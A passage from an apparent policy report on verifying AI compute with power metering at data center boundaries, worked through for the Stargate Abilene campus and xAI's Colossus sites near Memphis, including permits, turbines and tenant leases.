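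Load shape is probably most useful for checking specific claims. If a company declares that it switched off a hall for two weeks or that a campus only serves users, sudden 50 MW swings every few seconds would call for an explanation, although the absence of such swings would prove little.

### Making the readings trustworthy

Verification researchers propose using energy data collected at different distances from the chips. Wasil and colleagues list energy monitoring, along with satellite imagery, among the methods that need little or no access to the state under suspicion. Energy monitoring of this kind suits the search for large, unexplained loads. Baker and colleagues consider sensors close to AI hardware that measure physical signals such as power draw, so that an inspector can compare the readings with the work the operator has declared. A boundary meter falls between these two approaches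 because it needs the host's consent but no equipment near the chips.

Neither government would have much reason to trust a meter the other had built. The inspecting state would worry about false readings, and the host state about spying or sabotage. The two sides could agree on a design and produce a batch of identical meters. The inspectors would then choose some at random to take apart and some to install, so neither side could tamper with a meter and be sure it would be used.

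Seals have to protect the whole measuring chain, including the transformers that scale down the current and voltage. Suppose a meter is set for a current transformer with a ratio of 400 to 1. If the host secretly replaces that transformer with an 800 to 1 model, the meter receives half the current it should and reports half the true power, even though it works correctly and its seal is intact.

To protect the data as well, a meter can digitally sign each reading with a secret key that it erases if someone opens the case. Each reading should also carry a time and a serial number, so that inspectors can detect deleted readings and old ones passed off as new. Nuclear inspectors already rely on seals and authenticated data from unattended instruments. However, a signature proves only that a reading came from the meter, so inspectors can't use it to detect current that bypassed the meter.

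Cross-checks are the best defense against that. The utility has its own billing meter, and often another instrument at the far end of the line, so inspectors can compare the readings after allowing for losses in between. A private utility that bills by the megawatt-hour would lose money if its customer's meter read low. A state-owned utility might accept the loss if its government wanted to hide a training run, so the comparison would be much weaker evidence there, and inspectors would have to rely more on gas deliveries, imagery and their own meters.

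Inspectors could also test the meters directly with load banks, which are essentially large electric heaters. Data center builders use them to check a site's power system before the servers arrive. An inspector could ask the operator to run a 10 MW load bank for an hour while keeping the rest of the site as steady as possible. If the boundary meter's reading rose by only 5 MW, something would be wrong with the meter or with the map of the wiring. Repeating the test on each supply line at short notice would make a permanent bypass risky for the operator.

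Detailed data could still reveal more than the host wants to share. From readings taken many times a second, a rival might learn when a company starts a large training run, and a saboteur could find a weak point. Hourly totals would be enough for the energy balance, so the meter could send those abroad and keep the detailed record on site under both sides' seals. Inspectors would examine that record only if the totals didn't add up or the two governments disagreed about a particular event.

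## Worked example: Stargate Abilene

Stargate Abilene suits the procedure better than most gigawatt campuses because its eight data center buildings stand together just north of Abilene, Texas, a single company owns the chips, and the chillers are easy to see. Developers originally planned a cryptocurrency mine there, according to *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (O'Brien, 2026). The site is now the flagship of Stargate, a data center program involving OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank.

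### Owners and users

Lancium develops the campus and its grid connections. Crusoe builds the data centers, Oracle owns the chips inside them, and OpenAI uses those chips. The procedure assigns a building to whoever owns its machines, so all eight buildings go in Oracle's group, and the account would list OpenAI as a tenant.

An inspector who searched the state's air permits for Oracle or OpenAI could easily miss the campus's gas plant. The permit files call the site "Longhorn Data Center". *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (Meszaros, 2025) shows that the permit passed from a company named Abilene DC 1 to the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association in June 2025. The transfer form describes the two as unaffiliated, but the association's responsible official and technical contact both used Crusoe email addresses. The form's coordinates are better than the names for matching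 the plant to the campus.

### The supplies

Four kinds of equipment can supply power to the eight buildings. The substation details come from *Abilene Data Center Development* by Mortenson, which built the substations.

| Supply | Capacity | History | Where to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First substation, 138 kV | 200 MW | Begun in May 2022, expanded in 2024 | Main transformers |
| Second substation, 345 kV | 1,000 MW | First transformer live in December 2025, all five by March 10, 2026 | Main transformers |
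| Gas plant, ten turbines | 360.5 MW | Finished in January 2026 | Each generator |
| 62 diesel generators | About 170 MW | Backup only | Running hours and fuel records |

Published figures for the gas plant range from 340 to 360.5 MW. The highest, in Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station*, comes from the permit documents, so it is the right figure for permitted capacity. The diesel total is the sum of the 62 entries in the permit file. It covers about 14% of the campus's estimated full load, so an analyst who assumed diesel backup for the full load would have estimated the gigawatt campus at 170 MW.

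Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* reports that Crusoe says the turbines are only for backup, but their permit allows continuous use. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said on a visit in 2025, "We're burning gas to run this data center." Floodlight's thermal images from late March 2026 show one of the ten turbines running, which could have been a test or part of the normal supply. Meters on the generators would settle the question. The permit reviewer noted that the plant does not sell electricity to a utility, so the account should show no exports.

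Even the measurement points changed during construction. Three of the second substation's five main transformers were temporary units, which Mortenson expected to finish replacing by October 2026. An inspector who had installed and sealed instruments there in March would have had to recheck them after each replacement.

### One account or two

A rule of one site per substation would probably put Buildings 1 and 2 behind the first substation and the other six behind the second. But Epoch AI estimates that each building needs 147 MW of facility power, so Buildings 1 and 2 would need 294 MW at full load, 94 MW more than the first substation's stated capacity. Unless the 2024 expansion raised that capacity, the other 94 MW would have to come from the gas plant or the second substation. Neither site's account would balance without another meter on the power passing between the sites.

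The campus should therefore be one account with two grid measurement points. Transfers between the substations then cancel out, and the total stays the same if Crusoe rewires a building from one to the other. Inspectors should still record the two readings separately so that they could trace a discrepancy to one substation.

### Closing the power estimate

Epoch AI had six sources for the campus's power capacity, which put each building at between 139 and 190 MW of facility power. It settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. For the whole campus:

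*8 × 147 MW = 1,176 MW*

That is about 1,180 MW, just under the substations' combined 1,200 MW. But Epoch AI used the substations as part of its evidence, so their capacity is not an independent check. With the gas plant, the campus could receive about 1,560 MW, enough even for the 1,520 MW total implied by the highest of the six estimates. An inspector who looked only at capacity could not rule out an undeclared load of about 380 MW, equal to more than two extra buildings.

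The estimate of IT power is firmer. Crusoe reported 103 MW per building, or 824 MW for all eight. In September 2026 Oracle reported 618 MW for six buildings, which is also 103 MW each. ENR's *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job* gives the builders' account of four halls of up to 25 MW in each building, or up to 100 MW per building. The three figures are consistent, but none is a meter reading, and all come from companies working on the project and may be based on the same design documents.

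### Outside estimates against company disclosures

Satellite images gave a good record of construction at Abilene. They showed when the buildings got their roofs, how many chillers were in place, and that by September 2025 five turbines had arrived and five were still under construction. It was much harder to tell when the chips inside had started working.

The first disagreement was over when Building 2 went live. Crusoe announced on September 30, 2025, that the first phase (Buildings 1 and 2) was live. But an image from four days earlier showed trucks and construction equipment at Building 2, so Epoch AI counted only Building 1. For Building 2, it used December 24, the expected completion date in a state filing. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* uses Crusoe's September date for the whole phase, so its timeline differs from Epoch AI's by about 100 MW for three months.

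On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) overestimated Abilene's capacity, putting it at 0.6 GW of facility power with four buildings operating. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational. Epoch AI took this to mean IT power, which matched two buildings, and moved the start dates of Buildings 3 and 4 from April 1 to late May. Its earlier estimate had been double the revised one, a difference of about 255,000 H100e. In images from March 24, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside Buildings 1 and 2, a clue that Buildings 3 and 4 were not yet operating.

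By late summer the estimate was too low. In July, Epoch AI could see roofs on Buildings 5 to 8 but had no confirmation that any of them was operating, so it still counted four buildings. On September 10, Oracle said it had delivered six buildings to its customer, 75% of the campus's capacity.

| Date in 2026 | Epoch AI's estimate at the time | Oracle's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| April 17–22 | 4 buildings, about 412 MW of IT power | 200 MW operational |
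| July 28 | 4 buildings, 412 MW | None |
| September 10 | 6 buildings, 618 MW, after the disclosure | 6 buildings, 618 MW delivered |
| November 1 | 8 buildings, 824 MW | None |

Oracle's chip deliveries are another check. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* reports that, according to Oracle's cloud chief, the company delivered 131,000 chips at Abilene from June to August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. That implies about 69,000 chips from March to May and 200,000 over the six months. At 50,000 chips per building, this is just enough to fill the four buildings Oracle added between its two disclosures.

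Based on the same numbers, even Epoch AI's revised date of May 23 for Buildings 3 and 4 seems too early. The two buildings hold 100,000 chips, and Oracle had delivered only about 69,000 that spring, although others could have arrived before March. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* also reported in June that the buildings were not yet online, citing a Crusoe press release.

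The evidence for the date of Buildings 7 and 8 is even weaker. Epoch AI noticed that Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had in September. It assumed that Building 3 had started operating seven months later, in April, and so expected Building 8 to start in early November. But Epoch AI has since changed Building 3's start date to May 23. By the same reasoning, Building 8 would start on about November 18, or later if Building 3 actually opened in June. Of the 824 MW in the current estimate, Oracle had confirmed 618 MW by September, and the other 206 MW depends on this comparison.

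A building can also stop working after it opens. Cleanview cites a report in The Information that problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter. The utility's meters would have recorded outages on that scale, but the buildings would have looked much the same in satellite images. Thermal images can help show whether a building is running. The energy data company SynMax reports in its *Vulcan Weekly Research* that its thermal drone survey confirmed Buildings 1 and 2 were operating, although SynMax sells such surveys and has an interest in promoting them.

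### The extension that went to Microsoft

OpenAI had considered expanding the campus to about 2.1 GW but said in March 2026 that it would put the extra capacity elsewhere. On March 27, Crusoe (2026) announced that it would build the extension for Microsoft instead. The plan includes two buildings, each with 336 MW of IT power, and a 900 MW power plant. Crusoe expects to energize the first building in mid-2027.

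Public records treat the extension as part of the existing site. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) describes the extension's first building as "the ninth data center on the south side of the existing developed site". The application for the extension's power plant has the same site number and coordinates as the existing plant, according to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*. But Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* lists the extension as a separate data center, with Microsoft as the chip owner and probable user.

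The procedure also makes the extension a separate account, because Microsoft will own the machines. If Oracle and OpenAI had kept the extension, all ten buildings would have been in one account with almost 1,500 MW of planned IT power. The change of customer moved 672 MW of that to Microsoft's account without changing where the buildings would stand.

Drawing the electrical boundary takes more care. At full load, the first eight buildings would use nearly all of the two substations' capacity, so the extension needs its own supply. Crusoe has applied for 1,398 MW of gas turbines, about 500 MW more than the plant it announced. In its summary, the state says only that the power is for "data center buildings" on the site, which could include Oracle's. An inspector would have to look for lines between the two halves of the site and meter any that exist.

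### The Shackelford County campus

OpenAI's next Texas campus, which the developer Vantage calls Frontier, is about 20 km from Abilene, in Shackelford County. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them, as at Abilene. The plan is for ten buildings with 1,400 MW of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW of facility power. Vantage's building filings give an Abilene address with the same ZIP code as Crusoe's, so an inspector sorting records by city could mistake the two campuses for one.

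The campus will run on gas engines owned by another company, VoltaGrid. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) reports that VoltaGrid received a permit on November 19, 2026, for 620 engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 MW. The new permit replaced one for 210 engines and 709 MW. An analyst who used the earlier permit to estimate the campus's size would have counted about a third of the planned load, while the new permit's capacity is almost 30% above that load. A rule that counted only grid connections could miss the campus, because Epoch AI lists on-site gas as the campus's only power source.

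The four boundary rules give different answers for the two sites:

| Rule | Same account as the eight buildings? Microsoft extension | Same account as the eight buildings? Shackelford |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical connection | No, if its supply is separate | No |
| Land | Probably, since both are on the same tract | No |
| Common owner or operator, within 10 km | No by chip owner; yes if Crusoe counts as the operator | No, because of the distance |
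| Network links | No, unless Microsoft and Oracle connect their machines | Yes, if Oracle links the two campuses |

The network rule is the hardest to apply to Shackelford. Oracle (2025) announced that the network design it uses at Abilene can connect hundreds of thousands of chips across multiple data centers. A link to Shackelford is therefore plausible, but the announcement does not show that Oracle plans one. An inspector would need to examine the fiber connections and ask Oracle which sites could take part in the same training run.

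Only distance keeps Shackelford out of the Abilene account. If Oracle put chips in a building halfway between the two campuses, within 10 km of each, the procedure would group the building and both campuses together. Under the current plans, an inspector would keep separate accounts for Oracle's Abilene campus, Microsoft's campus next door and Oracle's Shackelford County campus. A company-wide total would still combine Oracle's two campuses, which would have 2,224 MW of IT power once Shackelford is complete.

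## Worked example: xAI's sites around Memphis

xAI's data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, are harder to account for than the Abilene campus. The company ran its own gas turbines before the grid could supply enough power, and it put the turbines for its second data center in another state. xAI has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026 and now calls itself SpaceXAI, but most local records use the old name.

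Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory in an industrial park on Paul Lowry Road. Colossus 2 is roughly 13 km to the southeast, on Tulane Road near the Mississippi border. Its turbines are across the border in Southaven.

### Grid power at Colossus 1

The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), buys electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation. TVA's board approved 150 MW for xAI on November 7, 2024 (Saad, 2024, *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement*). The following May, MLGW (2025) reported that 8 MW of this came from an existing substation next door and 142 MW from a new one that xAI paid for. xAI had requested another 150 MW, which required a second new substation and another vote by TVA's board. MLGW expected to supply it by December 2025, for a total of 300 MW.

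In September 2025, the second new substation looked finished to Epoch AI but did not seem to be connected. By February 2026, cables ran from it to the building, and Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* concludes that the site now has 300 MW of grid power. However, Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) cites a Memphis Commercial Appeal report from around August that MLGW supplied less than 160 MW to xAI's two Memphis sites combined. Either the second 150 MW had not started or xAI was using far less than it had requested.

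Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 340 MW of IT power. Turbines on the site have to supply whatever the grid does not:

*on-site power needed = IT power × peak PUE − grid power*

| | Peak PUE of 1.2 | Peak PUE of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power at full load | 408 MW | 476 MW |
| On-site power needed with 300 MW from the grid | 108 MW | 176 MW |
| On-site power needed with 160 MW from the grid | 248 MW | 316 MW |

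Cleanview counted 12 turbines at the site in May 2026, with a rated capacity of about 198 MW. A Mississippi inventory of the same model gives an expected output of 13 MW per turbine in local conditions, instead of the rated 16.5 MW, which would reduce the total to 156 MW. With 300 MW from the grid, 156 MW from the turbines would be more than enough for full load at the lower PUE and slightly too little at the higher one. With 160 MW from the grid, the site could not run at full load at either PUE. It could still run at partial load, with a combined supply of 316 MW, or two thirds of what full load requires at the higher PUE. Readings from the substations and turbines would show which grid figure is right.

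An estimate based on the grid connection would have been much less accurate in the site's first months. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had 278 MW of IT power by February 17, 2025, but the first new substation did not look fully connected on March 6. If the old substation was supplying only 8 MW until then, the utility's meter measured less than 5% of the electricity the site could use.

An inspector would need a meter at each of the three substations. At the old one, the meter should go on the line to the data center, because that substation may also serve other companies in the park. MLGW supplies the site with natural gas too, so its gas meter could provide a check on the turbines.

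The grid readings will sometimes fall for reasons unrelated to computing. According to MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025), xAI has agreed to cut its grid consumption when regional demand is high. The turbines and the site's batteries can then take over and keep the servers running.

### The turbines at Colossus 1

An aerial photograph taken on March 31, 2025, for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, became the main evidence in a dispute over the site's turbines. That spring, 35 turbines were visible at the site, while xAI was seeking a permit for 15.

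The Federation of American Scientists says permits for 15 temporary turbines were offered in 2024, but on May 5, 2025, MLGW described xAI's application to the Shelby County Health Department as still pending. Probably none of the 35 turbines, therefore, had a permit when the photograph was taken. Americans for Responsible Innovation probably got its figure of 20 unpermitted turbines by subtracting the 15 that later received a permit.

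xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. In July 2025 the county approved 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October 19 shows 12. The Southern Environmental Law Center appealed the permit.

The image supports the Federation's conclusion that xAI was then within its limit. It does not show whether the turbines met the permit's pollution rules or how much electricity they generated. For compute accounting, the 35 turbines matter mainly because they suggest that the site could draw far more power than its grid connection supplied.

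### Colossus 2: halls in Tennessee, turbines in Mississippi

On July 22, 2025, MLGW (2025) stated that it was supplying about 0.5 MW to the Tulane Road site under an ordinary service agreement, and was not powering Colossus 2. Three months later, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had 239 MW of IT power. The electricity came from turbines in Southaven over private lines, so it never passed through MLGW's meter. In May 2026, Cleanview still found no utility power for the computing equipment. By June, the estimate of IT power was 946 MW, or about 1,320 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4.

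Accounting by grid connection would therefore have classed one of the world's largest AI data centers as a small commercial customer. Metering gas at the data halls would not have revealed the mistake either, because the fuel went to Southaven, and in May 2025 only a small domestic gas line served the Tulane Road site.

Searching by place would also have failed, because the data halls are in Tennessee, where MLGW holds the electricity records, while Mississippi regulates the turbines. Ownership is a better guide. Voltgrid News, citing the Commercial Appeal, reports that a company called MZX Tech owns the Tulane Road land, the power plant and another 104 acres in Southaven. In its lawsuit over the turbines, the NAACP, an American civil rights organization, describes MZX Tech as a wholly owned subsidiary of xAI (*Complaint*, 2026).

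Under the procedure for drawing boundaries, the state line does not affect what counts as part of the site. An inspector would start at the halls, follow the private lines to the turbines and include that power in the site total. The best place to measure it is where the lines reach the halls, because individual turbines are added and removed too quickly to measure one by one. At least 42 arrived between late March and mid-July 2026.

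An inspector should also check for imports or exports over the high-voltage lines that, according to Cleanview, still connect the power plant site to a nearby TVA gas plant. The batteries also need a meter. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports that a July 2026 satellite image shows 720 Tesla Megapacks, which are container-sized battery units.

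### How well outsiders counted the turbines

The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) with MZX Tech, dated July 30, has an unusually detailed list of 69 temporary turbines at Southaven, including each one's model, capacity, arrival date and retirement date. Their rated capacities total 1,776 MW, and their expected output in local conditions totals 1,702 MW.

The arrival dates can help check earlier counts. Turbines that left before July may be missing from the list, so its totals for earlier dates are minimums.

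| Date | Outside count | Turbines on the state's list by then | Expected output of listed turbines |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 27 turbines, 495 MW (Cleanview) | At least 26 | 492 MW |
| April 14, 2026 | 33 turbines (the groups suing xAI) | At least 37 | 805 MW |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 turbines, about 1,300 MW (Cleanview) | At least 58 | 1,387 MW |

Cleanview's count from satellite images in May was almost exactly right. The groups suing xAI were probably using older information, since ten turbines on the list had arrived in the three weeks before the groups filed.

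Identifying the turbine model is harder. Cleanview's timeline mentions seven operating Titan 350 turbines at Southaven in September 2025, but the state's list has seven of the smaller Titan 130s from that August and no Titan 350s. If these are the same seven machines and the state's list is right, Cleanview's timeline overstates their rated capacity by about 130 MW.

### Permits and litigation in Mississippi

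A search for air permits would have missed the turbines in Southaven for most of their first year. In a letter of July 29, 2025, the state regulator accepted that turbines on trailers were "mobile sources" and did not need the usual permit if each stayed no longer than twelve months. On March 11, 2026, the state issued a construction permit for 41 permanent turbines totaling about 1,200 MW. Two months later, according to Cleanview, xAI had installed none of them. The permit therefore covered a planned power plant and not the turbines supplying Colossus 2, which had no permit.

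The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14, 2026, over 27 of the temporary turbines. They argue that the Clean Air Act requires a permit for a pollution source of this size. Their complaint cites a federal rule under which a turbine counts as stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if mounted on a vehicle. They want the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, require better pollution controls and impose fines, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing them.

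xAI's defense rests partly on the regulator's exemption. The company also argued that the NAACP could not sue on its members' behalf and that states have the main responsibility for air quality, as Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports. The US Justice Department supported xAI in June with a statement that the military relies on its Grok model. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut down the turbines, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. That reply is useful evidence for an energy account, since it confirms that the halls depended on the Southaven plant.

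In the July agreement, the regulator agreed with xAI that the turbines had not violated state permitting rules and let 13 of them stay beyond twelve months, until the end of 2026, because the permanent turbines were late. In return, MZX Tech had to stop adding temporary turbines after July 15 and report every two weeks on those it had shut down. The company says it will remove all 69 by July 2027. Environmental groups told the Memphis Flyer that the agreement would allow "illegal air pollution" to continue for another year.

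The federal court has since rejected part of xAI's argument. On October 20 it turned down the Justice Department's attempt to end the case, and on October 30 Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss it. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's federally approved air-quality plan. The ruling does not decide whether xAI broke the law. Voltgrid News reports that Mississippi has upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines after the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed it.

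The electricity counts whether or not the turbines are legal, so an inspector does not need to settle this dispute. But it shows why an agreement should require a declaration of every generator, including temporary ones. Otherwise, an exemption in air-quality law could leave more than a gigawatt of generation out of the permit files.

### The 500-kilovolt grid connection

On November 29, 2026, Musk posted that the Colossus 2 data center was being connected to TVA's grid "at half a megavolt" (500 kilovolts) and that the link would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power".

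TVA's statements support only part of this. After its board meeting on August 20, TVA (2026) listed an approval for "Load Greater than 100 megawatts" without naming the customer. The Commercial Appeal identified the customer as MZX Tech, which would buy directly from TVA and build the lines and transformers itself. The approval gives only a minimum load, so it is compatible with a gigawatt but does not confirm it.

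Days after Musk's post, TVA announced that Colossus 2 had joined its network, according to *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The report attributes the figure of almost a gigawatt to Musk, so TVA's announcement is evidence for the connection but not for its capacity. It adds that a dedicated gas plant is meant to remain the main source of power, with the grid's share rising over time.

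This is a larger role for the grid than local officials had expected. In August 2025, MLGW's chief executive thought TVA might not supply much power to xAI (Hardiman, 2025, *TVA likely to be backup power for xAI*).

The grid connection makes Colossus 2 easier to measure, because a meter at the main transformers could record all the power from TVA. It could also bring the site under NERC's proposed rules for computing sites. But an inspector would still need the meters on the private lines. If Musk's figure is right and the permanent turbines produce 1,200 MW, the grid would provide less than half of the available power.

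### Outside estimates and SpaceX's filing

SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing gives chip counts and "compute power" for three phases at Colossus 2. Epoch AI converts these figures to IT power.

| Phase | Chips in the filing | "Compute power" in the filing | Epoch AI's running total of IT power | Epoch AI's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | About 110,000 | About 210 MW | 239 MW | October 2025 |
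| Second cluster | 110,000 | 220 MW | 490 MW | April 2026 |
| Next expansion | At least 220,000 | Over 400 MW | 946 MW | June 2026 |

The third phase is less certain than the first two. The filing describes it as an expansion and gives only minimum figures. Epoch AI's checks against cooling equipment and turbines suggested that xAI had completed it by mid-June, and Mississippi's list supports this. By June 15, at least 60 turbines with an expected output of 1,432 MW had arrived, enough to supply 946 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.4 with about 110 MW to spare.

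The number of chips is harder to confirm. The filing's three phases add up to at least 440,000 chips, while Cleanview gives roughly 550,000. Both could be right if xAI installed more than the minimum, but the difference is about 280,000 H100e, as much as all of Colossus 1.

Epoch AI's figure for IT power rose from 946 MW in early November to 1,246 MW in the December ranking. The August entry had projected the next increase for February 2027, when a third building was due to bring the total to 1,531 MW. Anyone comparing entries from different months would need to know whether a change came from new hardware or from a new estimate.

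The power supply offers a way to test the higher figure. At a PUE of 1.4, 1,246 MW of IT power requires about 1,740 MW for the whole facility. If MZX Tech followed its retirement schedule, the temporary turbines could produce only about 1,430 MW by early December. The remaining 310 MW would have to come from permanent turbines or the new TVA link, unless some of the computing equipment was idle. At a PUE of 1.2, the gap shrinks to about 65 MW. Meter readings from the first weeks of December would show whether power use rose when the link opened.

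### How many accounts

The two Memphis data centers should have separate accounts. They have the same owner, but they are more than 10 km apart and have separate grid connections and turbines. Both lease capacity to other companies, but that does not change the accounting boundaries.

| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Former Electrolux factory | Tulane Road halls, plus the Stateline Road building if it holds computing equipment |
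| Grid measurement points | Three MLGW substations | 500 kV connection and the small MLGW supply |
| Other measurement points | Turbines, batteries and any solar supply | Private lines from Southaven, batteries |
| IT power in Epoch AI's estimates | 340 MW | 1,246 MW |

xAI owns a former warehouse on Stateline Road in Southaven. It belongs with Colossus 2 because it is close to the Tulane Road halls, even though it is in another state. An inspector should identify it by its address. The NAACP complaint uses the name "Colossus 3" for a planned data center near the Southaven turbines, but SpaceX has since given that name to a project in Arizona.

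One could reasonably use a single account for both sites. Heffernan's figure of 1,290 MW for one Memphis campus is close to the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites at the time, 340 and 946 MW. Moving chips between the sites would also leave a combined account unchanged. But combining them would make errors harder to locate. A missing 100 MW would be nearly a third of Colossus 1's IT power but only 6% of the combined total. A company-wide total can track transfers between the sites without merging their accounts.

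Splitting Colossus 2 at the state line would be a mistake, because the Mississippi account would show a power plant with almost no computing, and the Tennessee account would show more than a gigawatt of computing with no local source for most of its electricity. The US government could declare both halves together. If a campus like this crossed an international border, the country with the data halls would have no authority over the generators, so the two governments would have to agree on a shared meter where the private power lines cross.

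## Checking what moves inside the campus

A company can change who uses a campus, what its chips are doing or which chips it has while the site's outward appearance and total power stay much the same. These internal reallocations therefore don't change the account at the boundary. There are four kinds, and each leaves different traces.

| Change | At the substation | In imagery | In public records |
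|---|---|---|---|
| New tenant | Usually nothing, perhaps a different daily pattern | Nothing | Announcements and securities filings, if the companies make any |
| New workload | Total may stay the same, pattern may change | Nothing | Rarely anything |
| New chips in the same halls | A small dip during the work, then a similar total | Deliveries, and new cooling if the chips need it | Company spending, sometimes a building permit |
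| Chips moved between halls | Nothing, unless the halls have different meters | Perhaps a truck at a loading bay | Usually nothing |

A new tenant only needs access to the servers, so nobody has to build anything or apply for a permit. Changing the workload is even easier, because the company that schedules jobs on the chips can assign different ones.

New chips leave the most evidence, since technicians have to remove the old servers and often change the pipes and cabling. But the operator can spread the work out. Abilene has 32 halls of up to 25 MW each, so refitting them one at a time would take about 3% of the campus's IT power offline, much less than the normal variation in load.

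Moving chips between halls adds no computing capacity, but it can make a count inaccurate. Inspectors who count one hall on Monday and another on Tuesday may miss some chips or count them twice if technicians move them overnight. A company could also move AI chips into a building it had declared as an ordinary data center.

### The Colossus leases

The clearest public example began on May 6, 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gave that capacity as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, available within the month. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) listed the chips as H100, H200 and GB200.

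One of the world's largest AI data centers changed users with little visible change to the site. In an image from June 15, Epoch AI found no major changes since February, although solar panels had been added beside the building. Epoch AI relied on the announcement for the date when Anthropic started using the site.

The workload probably changed too. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that SpaceX was shifting its training to Colossus 2, while Anthropic would use the capacity mainly for inference (running finished models for users). *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with network delays and mismatched chips when connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers.

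Anthropic soon extended the deal to Colossus 2. Its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, announced this in a post, according to Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal*, and SpaceX also disclosed it in its stock-market filing of May 20. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that the filing gave a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and let either company leave on 90 days' notice. According to a passage from the filing quoted in Willison (2026), SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 at the same time. A meter at the campus boundary would have recorded the power used to train Grok and to serve Claude's users as a single load.

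The other user of Colossus 2 is Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the filing, describes plans to train jointly owned models with Cursor on SpaceX's chips. By August, Epoch AI listed Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as the site's users. Images from that spring and summer showed new cooling equipment at Colossus 2, but the equipment would have looked the same whoever was using the chips.

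Even the filings left a lot out. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' disclosures. SpaceX's final prospectus, dated June 12, put Anthropic's share at about 325,000 chips across both sites. Subtracting the 220,000 at Colossus 1 leaves about 105,000 at Colossus 2, roughly a quarter of the chips there. Anthropic's October stock-market filing described amended agreements that would cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December.

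We can't tell from that price how many chips Anthropic has now. Under the June terms, Anthropic was paying about $3,800 a month per chip, and at that rate $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 chips. But Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $8,400 per chip, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. At Google's rate, $3.1 billion would rent only about 370,000 chips.

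SpaceX has not named Anthropic in its filings since the prospectus. Its third-quarter report attributes 34.5% of revenue to "Customer B", which Bloomberg later identified as Anthropic. The public might have learned much less if the two companies had not both been preparing to sell shares.

The tenants could also change again quickly. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that if the Anthropic agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. Later that month, SpaceX agreed to supply another AI company, Reflection AI, for $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*).

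SpaceX measures its capacity by "Nameplate Compute Draw," the number of installed chips multiplied by the power each needs. It was 1.0 GW for the company's data centers at the end of March. The figure stays the same when a tenant or workload changes, or when chips move between those data centers.

### A training run in a tenth of Abilene

A reallocation within one campus can be large enough to matter for AI policy. If OpenAI used a tenth of the 1,019,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates for Abilene in a single training run lasting 90 days, at 40% of peak 8-bit performance, the run would perform:

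*102,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ operations*

The threshold for presumed systemic risk in the European Union's AI Act is 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶. The run would pass the European threshold in about a day and a half and the Californian one in two weeks. Its final total would be about 60 times the European threshold and six times the Californian one.

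The total depends on the assumptions, but not enough to change the conclusion. These chips perform 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed, so using it would lower the total to about 3 × 10²⁶. Halving the assumed utilization as well would lower it to about 1.6 × 10²⁶.

The run would need about 40,000 chips, fewer than one of Abilene's eight buildings holds. The same chips might otherwise have been serving users, so the run wouldn't necessarily use extra electricity, and an inspector looking for unexplained power use might find none.

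### New chips at the same power

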